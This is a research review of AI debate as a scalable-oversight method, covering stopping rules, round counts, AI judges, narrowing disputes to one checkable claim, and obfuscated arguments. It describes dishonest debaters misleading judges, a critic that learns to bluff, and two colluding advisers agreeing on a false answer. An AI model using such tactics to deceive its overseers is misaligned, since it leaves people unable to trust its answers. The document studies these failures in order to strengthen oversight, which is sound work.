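Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. Michael and colleagues worried that a length penalty would lead a debater who expected to lose to try to lose faster, perhaps by making worse arguments. Their debaters could not end the debate themselves, so arguing badly would have been the only way to reduce the penalty. If debaters can resign, they can avoid further penalties without arguing badly, so this worry is not a reason to reject a length penalty.

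In the team's early pilots, the judge took no part and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their own case. The researchers suspect the cause was the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how things look to someone who doesn't know what you know. A debater who has read the whole story may think a quotation is decisive when it means little to a judge who hasn't. At other times, debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point, and their opponents drew them into arguing over it repeatedly.

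This could undermine any rule that relies on debaters to know where the judge stands. The final version of the experiment addressed this by showing the debaters the judge's probabilities after each round, so that a debater who was behind would know it. Resignation would presumably work better with the same information.

In a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic under opposed rewards. The prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws. Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was right. By late in training it rarely did, and instead complained about skipped steps or ambiguous wording. The critic had no separate option to resign, but the result is what one would expect if it was neither rewarded for conceding nor penalized for objecting.

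### Do more rounds make the verdict more accurate?

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on questions from the same collection, and neither length significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues think their own debates did better partly because they had no fixed end. Debaters who may always face another reply have more reason not to lie. But the 2022 judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds and could not question the debaters. Because all of these conditions changed together, we can learn little about the effect of the number of rounds alone from comparing the two studies.

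In most experiments that changed only the number of rounds, the first exchange mattered far more than later ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Changing the number of turns seemed to have little effect. Human judges might still make better use of a long debate.

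The clearest comparison comes from Elasky and colleagues, who removed the rebuttals from their debates. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic stated whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings they tried. In those three, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time, and the critic's first statement accounted for the whole improvement.

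A judge who keeps the same verdict after a full set of rebuttals is at least behaving like a settled judge. These judges were therefore probably settled by the end of the opening statements in most cases, although better debaters might have found rebuttals that changed their minds. In the other two pairings, debate did not help, with or without rebuttals. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion rather than check it. More rounds of argument don't fix either problem.

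Longer debates also add little when the debaters repeat themselves. In the New York experiment, debates between copies of GPT-4 lasted 3.8 rounds on average, about one more than debates between people, but the judges gained almost no information per round. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had appeared earlier in the session, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

An extra round helped in one of the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues. They compared debates that ended after the critique with debates in which the first debater could reply to it. In early runs with the normal judge, the reply made no difference because the judge was already performing well. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the reply made verdicts more reliable during training, and the model ended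 up solving problems almost as accurately as it did with the normal judge and no reply.

The handicapped judge probably couldn't solve the problems alone, so it had more to gain from the debaters. It is less clear how the reply helped, since the critic went on bluffing and the first debater used its reply for bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts on finished debates, and they note that rebuttals might still help in training. Kenton and colleagues' result suggests that they can, at least when the judge is weak.

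Some related experiments used discussions between models that are further from the 2018 proposal. Their results also level off after a few rounds:

- *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested debate as a way to judge whether AI outputs were harmful. Agreement with the reference labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three. It then slipped to 0.72 after five.
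- The pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026) used 50 difficult science questions, with no separate judge and the majority answer as the verdict. Most of the improvement came by the fourth round.
- In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), an AI judge scored the quality of debates on 20 motions after four, six and eight turns. The average was already about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the later gains were too small to distinguish from zero. With so few motions and a single judge, its authors do not treat this as support for stopping early.

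Some questions may still need long debates. Nearly all of these experiments used questions whose full content fits on a few pages, and one good objection was often enough to show that an answer was wrong. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the number of rounds needed depends on how many facts the answer depends on, and a dispute over a long research project could involve many more facts than a multiple-choice question does. The experiments do show that extra rounds are not valuable in themselves, so a fixed limit of two or three may be reasonable for short, checkable questions.

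### AI judges and automatic stopping

AI judges can make the opposite mistake from people. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-3.5 debate 100 of the easier questions from the collection that Michael and colleagues used. The judge, also GPT-3.5, chose after every round whether to continue the debate or vote, up to a limit of five rounds.

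The judge nearly always chose to continue. Its probabilities showed the same indecision for the first four rounds and moved apart only in the fifth, when the prompt reminded it that this was the last round and that it had to decide. The timing suggests that the reminder, more than the arguments, produced the verdict. Unlike the New York judges, this one apparently faced no penalty for continuing. GPT-3.5 is also an old and weak model by current standards, so the result may reflect the instructions more than what AI judges can do.

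In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025), Hu, Tan and colleagues tested a statistical rule that ends the discussion without leaving the decision to a judge. Seven copies of a model judged each question, read each other's responses and revised their judgments, for up to ten rounds. After each round, the program counted how many of the seven were right on each question and estimated how accuracy was distributed across all the questions. It then measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves for this distribution and the previous round's (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The discussion ended once the gap had stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

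Requiring two rounds in a row mattered. On one task, the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below 0.05 by the third round and then rose again, and the discussion ran until the eighth. Across 22 combinations of model and task, discussions stopped after two to eight rounds, with an average of just over five. The rule therefore saved nearly half of the rounds, and accuracy was never more than about one percentage point below that of the full ten.

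The rule saves rounds, but it can't be used to decide whether a particular debate is finished. It relies on a count of correct judgments, so someone must already know the right answers, and it stops debate on the whole set of questions at once. Developers could use it on test questions to choose a sensible number of rounds for similar questions later. They would also need to check that discussion helps at all. On one set of reasoning tasks, the seven copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% by simple majority vote without discussion and 74.0% after ten rounds.

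Opinions in these panels settled quickly, but not always on the right answer. On one of the harder tasks, the seven judges had mostly become either all correct or all wrong on each question by the second round. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examines this effect in a panel of six AI judges. The share of unanimous decisions rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one round of debate, while accuracy in the main experiment barely changed. Of the judges who changed their minds, 96.3% moved towards the majority they had just seen.

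Arguments may have contributed little to the rise in agreement. Just asking the judges to reconsider, without showing them what the others thought, produced about 80% of it. A rule that stops a debate as soon as the panel agrees would therefore end nearly all of these debates after one round. It would also discard useful information, because disagreement in the first round had helped to identify the decisions that were likely to be wrong.

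### Ending when the two sides agree

When debaters have opposed rewards, neither has a reason to adopt the other's view. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead ask two AI advisers to work out together which of their answers is right. On each turn, each adviser identifies the premise or step that causes their disagreement, then reconsiders and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when both give the same answer, or after five turns. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the verdict.

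The researchers compared this with debates in which neither side could change its answer, so every debate ran the full five turns. They used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. Average accuracy over all tests was as follows.

| How the judge reached a verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone, without advisers | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
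| After reading two advisers who argued separately | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But after debate, the judges did no better on average than if they had picked one of the two advisers at random, which would have made them right half the time. Always believing the better adviser in each pair would have made them right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than they were after disagreement resolution.

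The judge also had very little to do, because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Over a third of the final verdicts were still wrong, nearly always because both advisers had agreed on the wrong answer. Some of the agreement came from one adviser, GPT-4o, giving way easily. It changed its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%.

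With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate than debate for the weakest judges, but about three points less accurate for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can learn from opposing arguments, while a weak one finds it easier to check a conclusion the advisers have already reached.

The protocol also assumes that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can be sure of that. Two dishonest advisers with a shared goal could agree on a false answer in the first turn, and this rule would then end the discussion.

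## How is a dispute too large to show reduced to one claim a person can check?

In most experiments on stopping, the judge read everything the debaters wrote. No judge could do this for a proof of several thousand pages or a simulation with a billion steps. Narrowing makes the debaters search the long argument for the place where they disagree, so the judge only has to check there.

### Counting primes

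Irving and colleagues illustrate narrowing with the question of how many prime numbers are below some very large limit. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but does not have time to test every number below the limit.

In a small example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Bob says which half has the wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

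| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 | 2 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 | 1 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 | 0 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 | 0 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

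Alice's two figures must add up to the one she is defending, or the judge will notice at once. If that figure is false, at least one of the two must also be false, so Bob always has a false figure to dispute. Alice can only choose which figure includes the extra prime. If she had said six and given true figures each time she split the range, every claim Bob could dispute would have been true, and he would have lost at the end.

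Each step halves the range, so narrowing N numbers to one takes log₂ N steps. That is 4 steps for 16 numbers, 20 for a million and 333 for all numbers of up to 100 digits. For the 100-digit range, the fastest exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ operations, while the judge would do 333 additions and test one number.

This method saves work only for the judge. Bob still has to know which half is wrong, and at the start this may be about as hard as answering the original question. The theory in the 2018 proposal assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows. Real debaters sometimes won't know which half is wrong, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

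Narrowing a dispute requires a simple rule, agreed at the start, that turns correct answers to the smaller questions into a correct answer to the larger one. Li and colleagues call this rule a one-step aggregator. For the primes, the rule is addition, but other rules work too. A proof's conclusion holds if every step does, and a claim about a field of research might hold if most of the sound papers support it. A person also has to be able to check that the breakdown is fair, because otherwise Alice could win by splitting the question into true claims that don't settle it. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 still follows this plan and gives the human judge a single sub-claim at the end.

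### Simulations and training runs

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice gives the state of the system at the end and halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until they agree on the state before a single step but disagree on the state after it. The judge then computes that step. A simulation with a million steps takes 20 rounds.

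Irving and colleagues use related reasoning to show that, in principle, a debate of reasonable length between perfect debaters can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge is limited to fast computations. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since no practical AI system could solve everything in PSPACE.

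The halving method fails when a simulation involves randomness. Suppose a simulation includes 100 coin tosses and Alice says they all came up heads. The chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰, but any single toss could have come up heads, so Bob has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, would make the simulation deterministic. Irving and colleagues doubt that practical debaters could learn to play that version, especially in a chaotic environment, and they left the problem open.

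*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol, introduced by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2024, in which Alice states only the probability of the next outcome. If Bob accepts her figure, the protocol, rather than Alice, draws the outcome at random and the debate continues. If he disputes it, the debate stops and the judge rules on that one probability. Alice wins if Bob never disputes anything.

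Engineers have also built a working system that narrows disputes over neural network training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who pays two companies to do the same training run and gets back two different networks. The client can't afford to repeat the training. Each company saves copies of its network at intervals and sends the client a hash of each copy, a short code that would almost certainly change if the copy did. The client finds the first pair of hashes that differ. The companies then re-run the training just before that point, saving copies more often, until they have traced the disagreement to one training step. Within that step, they compare hashes for each operation in turn. The client then recomputes one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

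This method builds on earlier work by Canetti and colleagues, who split the computation in two in each round. Verde compares up to about 100 hashes at once to finish in fewer rounds. With 100 per round, three rounds are enough for a million training steps. Computers can easily compare 100 hashes, but a human judge would probably prefer to consider two claims at a time.

The method requires honest companies to get exactly the same result. They might not, because computers round off numbers and different hardware adds them in different orders. Arun and colleagues had to write software that keeps the order the same, which added around 60% overhead to training a small language model. Two honest experts may also disagree about a step in a medical argument, which software can't prevent.

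### The first mistake in a proof

A debater can sometimes skip the halving and go straight to the error. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem and a definition. They argue over smaller and smaller steps until they reach a single logical inference.

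Alice has to name the first mistake because this commits her to accepting everything before it. If she could name any mistake, she could lose the argument about the lemma and then dispute the theorem behind it, then whatever that theorem relies on, for as long as she liked. The rule also lets the judge take the earlier statements as given, because both debaters accept them.

The judge may not need to understand the terms. In an example from category theory, the debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that her denial contradicts the claims she agreed to, and rule against her.

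Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about reducing a dispute to one claim, and with good reason. People might be bad at checking inferences full of words they don't know. One debater might also make a flawed statement that sounds logical, and the other might miss the flaw. The researchers left both questions to experiments.

### Why debaters must fix their claims in advance

In the example of counting primes, suppose Alice could revise her figures after Bob disputed the numbers from 9 to 16. She could concede that this half contains only two primes and say that the first half contains five. When Bob turned to the first half, she could move the extra prime back. The claim she was defending would always be true, so the debate would never reach a false one. Precommitment prevents this by holding her to each figure she gives. In Verde, the hashes serve this purpose, since a company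 that has sent one can't later produce a different copy of the network that matches it.

In the six-pixel version of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, precommitment raised the honest debater's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9%. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits.

When the liar had to commit to a digit, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. The liar could still use the best available lie, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting it change its lie during the game.

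But this was an early toy test. The debaters could try out any set of pixels on the judge, and they couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a verbal claim can be false or vague. The results also depended on what the debaters could show. When a lying debater won, it had usually passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

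The cat-or-dog game with the hidden photograph is closer to an argument in words. The human players may say anything about the picture, true or false, but each may also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. In one example, Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat, marks a small rectangle, and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They are now disagreeing about the colour of one spot instead of the whole animal, and Alice can settle the dispute by revealing a pixel.

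Letting each player reveal one pixel is usually enough, because the threat of a reveal deters both from lying in their other claims. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can use his pixel to expose her and win. If he doesn't challenge her claim, the judge can assume it is true. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI played the game informally and found that the honest player usually won. Because inventing a detailed lie is hard work, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

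### The 2019 trials at OpenAI

Narrowing proved much harder when people argued about physics. *Writeup* describes trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

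The early debates had almost no structure beyond debaters taking turns to write up to 350 characters. Clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. The honest debater was supposed to home in on the flaw in the other's argument, but the dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked a question of their own. The judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

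Dishonest debaters could also set up the problem in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this framework, the judge never heard a proper case for the right answer.

Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote rules that forced the debaters to narrow the dispute:

- In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims, written at the same time, so that neither controls the framework.
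- Each then objects to parts of the other's argument.
- A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it.
- One of the challenged objections becomes the whole subject of the next round.

The debate ends when it reaches the round limit or no challenged objections remain. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

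Explicit recursion of this kind made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still shift the meanings of their terms. They had only 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument, which left little room for definitions. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and argues that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If the honest debater disputes the second claim, the dishonest one can say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the honest debater objects that this counts 5 twice, the dishonest one can say that "between" excludes 5. Either defence works as long as the judge hears only one of them. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air bubble and sometimes did not.

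The remedy was to let debaters question earlier copies of their opponent. Each copy is taken from when the opponent made the claim, so its answers can't depend on which part of the argument is later attacked. In the example about primes, the honest debater asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10, which makes the second claim false, since 7 is the only such prime. If several copies gave conflicting answers, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only if a debater quotes an answer.

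Barnes and colleagues called this procedure cross-examination, although theorists now often use the word for something simpler. It works as a form of precommitment, because the dishonest debater must settle the details of an argument at the start without writing them all down. The halving method for simulations breaks down when the system's state is too large to describe to the judge, because a dishonest debater can describe the midpoint vaguely and reinterpret it later. The honest debater can pin down one detail at a time by questioning copies. According to Barnes and colleagues, this raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

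An AI developer can save a copy of a model but not of a person, so the researchers approximated this by replaying part of the debate. If a debater gave an answer that the opponent hadn't expected, both returned to the earlier round, fixed the answer and started again from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept sending the debate back.

The evidence that questioning copies helped comes from several practical examples, which is much weaker than a measured gain in accuracy. Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection or never raises one. The right conclusion depends on the debaters' strategy, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to conclude. The team later looked for outsiders to try to break the rules, and in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* it offered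 $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

### Should the judge rule on the last claim or the whole question?

Under the 2019 rules, whoever wins the final round wins the debate. The judge may read earlier rounds to understand what the final claim means, but should not weigh the two cases as a whole. Barnes and colleagues wanted to spare the judge that task because they expected it to become impossible in fields the judge doesn't understand. The rule also gives debaters a reason to be careful throughout, since any claim they make could decide the debate.

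One can object that an honest judge would not vote this way. The judge in the earlier example can add only two numbers and has to settle the sum of a million numbers. By the end of the debate, this judge has seen about twenty rounds of subtotals and can verify only the last and smallest sum. That isn't enough to know the total, so a judge who votes for whichever total seems more likely has to rely on which debater seems more trustworthy.

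Debaters would then learn to state a total confidently and refuse to break it down, because giving subtotals only creates opportunities for refutation. Catching the opponent in an error might not help much, because the judge could think the error made no difference to the total. If the judge instead rules on the last exchange, a debater who refuses to give a breakdown can lose for breaking the rules, and one false subtotal is enough to lose the debate.

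However, ruling on the last exchange can reward a worse answer. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16 and Bob says there are nine. Bob can find the false step in Alice's count and win, although his answer is further from the correct count, six. Verde has the same limitation. If one of the companies is honest, the client always accepts the right network, but if both cheat, the client catches one and accepts the other's wrong result.

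The main reply is that the two kinds of verdict should agree by the end of training. If the debaters are so good that any false claim loses, the winning answer is true. A judge who knows this would believe that answer, and so would vote the same way under either rule. Barnes and colleagues likewise tell their judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. This assumption is false when both are lying, but it doesn't harm the equilibrium, because honesty is the best strategy as long as an honest debater beats any dishonest one.

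This seems right about the end of training, but it doesn't explain how training reaches that point. Early on, both debaters will make many false claims, and the verdict may depend on whose false claim the judge ends up checking. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not reliably reward a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest. Putting each debater's answer through its own round of narrowing would probably help, since Bob's nine would then face the same scrutiny as Alice's seven.

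Many recent experiments do not narrow the dispute to one claim. The judges in the main debates of Elasky and colleagues received the whole transcript. Kenton and colleagues told their AI judge to decide only whether Alice's original answer was correct, whatever happened in the later exchanges. This makes sense for a mathematics problem whose solution is short enough for the judge to read in full.

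Researchers at Anthropic and New York University also chose, for debate in general, to have the judge evaluate the entire argument instead of one decisive point. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes their agenda, which Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham wrote up. The researchers expected this approach to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take an enormous amount of work to settle and others might be impossible. The judge learns by practicing on questions with known answers. In an early test, two debaters each wrote a single statement about a story without seeing the other's, and training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge given the same training but shown only the question and the possible answers scored 67.0%.

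The worry about brittleness is reasonable because, after narrowing, the verdict depends on a single check, and a judge who gets that check wrong gets the whole question wrong. A judge who reads everything might notice that something doesn't fit. But these experiments provide little evidence for or against narrowing, because their judges never had to rely on it.

### How little the judge has to read

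If narrowing works, the judge can ignore nearly all of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much the judge still has to read by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Their result from February 2026 concerns questions that a logic circuit can answer. Such a circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most

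log₂ s + 3 bits.

The proof uses what theorists call cross-examination, in which one debater sets out every step and the other points to one alleged error. Alice, who says that the circuit's final output is 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Suppose he names gate 4,117, an AND gate. The judge looks up three of Alice's values and finds that she gave the gate's inputs as 1 and 0 and its output as 1. An AND gate can't output 1 from those inputs, so Bob wins.

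If the true final output is 1, Alice must either make a mistake at some gate or contradict her claim by writing down a 1 at the end. Bob can point to either. In a circuit with a million gates, naming a gate takes about 20 bits and reading its values takes 3 more. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

But Alice has to write down a million values. In a variant that resembles halving, the debaters start from the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a single bit of the original question. The transcript is short, but the judge has to read all of it, and its length grows with the circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would have to read up to 1,001 bits instead of 23.

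No protocol could do much better than the logarithm. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can read from fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must therefore read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that letting the judge choose at random would save at most about three bits.

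Cross-examination can also cover the judge's own work. When a debate ends, Alice can write out, step by step, how the judge should evaluate the transcript, and Bob can point to an error in that evaluation. The judge then checks only the disputed step. So for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

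Twenty-three bits is less than three characters of text. A human judge ruling on one step in the design of an experiment would need at least a few sentences, plus enough context to understand them. A person's ruling is also less predictable than the output of a logic gate.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to find the one wrong gate among a million, however much computation that takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models would need as few bits as the theory predicts.

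## When does narrowing fail to find the error?

Narrowing depends on the honest debater knowing which part of the opponent's case is wrong. A debater with limited computing power may not know, and a dishonest opponent can exploit this.

### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a weakness that remained under the stricter rules from their physics trials. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew contained an error, but neither could find the error with reasonable effort. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

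Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are vastly harder to find. Suppose Alice says the number is prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain the factor as far as anyone can tell, and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. One of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob knows this from the test, but he can't say which one without making real progress towards factoring the number.

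So Bob guesses, and 999 times out of 1,000 he picks a range with no factor in it. Alice splits that range into smaller ones, and everything she says about them is true. The debate ends at a claim such as "this number does not divide RSA-2048". The judge does the division, correctly finds that the claim is true and rules for Alice, even though her original answer is false.

A penalty for speaking makes this worse. If each statement lowers Bob's score by 0.05 and he has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, his best move is to resign, even though he knows that Alice is wrong. Under Barnes and Christiano's own rules, a debater had to give up a small part of its score to choose which claim to pursue next, and the debate ended when neither debater would. This was meant to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, but it would also make honest debaters give up against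 an obfuscated argument.

Letting Bob win by saying that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help either, because he could say this about any long argument. If Alice has a sound proof with 1,000 steps, and a dishonest Bob says that one of them is wrong but he can't tell which, the debate looks almost the same to the judge as the one about RSA-2048. In both, Bob insists that Alice's long argument contains an error, and the step the judge checks is correct. The judge would have to check hundreds of steps to tell the two debates apart.

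Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so Bob's failure to find one is not evidence for Alice's claim. They were more worried about the physics debates, because for every physics question they were studying, it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long, with about 30 claims in a tree that was less than half complete. On the final claims, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

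They also gave a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because in logic a false statement implies anything. Either way, exactly one of the two claims is false, and Bob has to work out whether A is true to know which. Alice can split each claim again with a new statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

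When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, Barnes said that the team had not tested this systematically. The evidence is therefore a few constructed examples, not a measured failure rate. There is still good reason to expect the problem to be common, because experts often know an answer from experience without having worked through explicit steps. That experience may be enough to show that a conclusion is wrong without helping them find the flaw in an argument that takes an unfamiliar approach.

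Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose an error. The argument has to be either short enough to search or robust enough that only a large number of errors could overturn it. Later theoretical work has tried both approaches.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) chose to search the whole argument. They assume that the right answer has a step-by-step justification, that a person could judge every step, and that the debaters can write the justification out in full and accurately predict how a person would judge each step.

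The procedure is the cross-examination used for the logic circuit. Alice sets out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge checks it. Alice can't hide an error because every step is small enough for Bob to check by predicting the judge's answer. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, she would have to write a separate line for every candidate factor, and there are far too many.

"Doubly efficient" means efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. If the justification has T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on T.

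People don't always agree about a step, so a second version uses the protocol described earlier for random simulations, in which Alice states probabilities. For example, in a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might leave out one study and say there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

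This version also requires that small changes in human judgment don't add up to a different answer. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most some number K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K², and for some arguments K is as large as the number of steps, which removes any saving. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol would require about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, though constants in proofs like this are usually far larger than necessary.

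The more serious limit is that Alice has to write out the full justification. For a programmer, this would mean documenting why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any possible criticism in advance. An AI system may also have learned shortcuts from its training data that no person could check directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical system that reaches an answer in 1,000 of its own steps. If each step would take 1,000 more to justify to a person, the full justification has a million steps.

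Alice can again make an obfuscated argument if she writes only her own 1,000 steps, Bob chooses one, and only that one is expanded into the 1,000 steps that a person could check. This would take 2,000 steps instead of a million, but it lets Alice include steps that neither debater can judge, such as the statements about ranges of factors.

One proposed fix for the shorter version was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. He could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice, one that had not seen the debate, which range contains a factor of the product. Only Bob would know the answer. This test isn't possible for some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where making up a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. A reader also objected that the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know".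 The reply was that her ignorance would only count against her if Bob's question was as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state this condition in a useful form.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* left the shorter version unsolved. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed Bob's task. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely an error is, not find it.

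1. Alice breaks her claim into a fixed number of sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is, which also gives a probability for each one.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, the judge rules on the claim.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she named the wrong direction. Before the last round, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the probability that his new figures for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with the judge's ruling.

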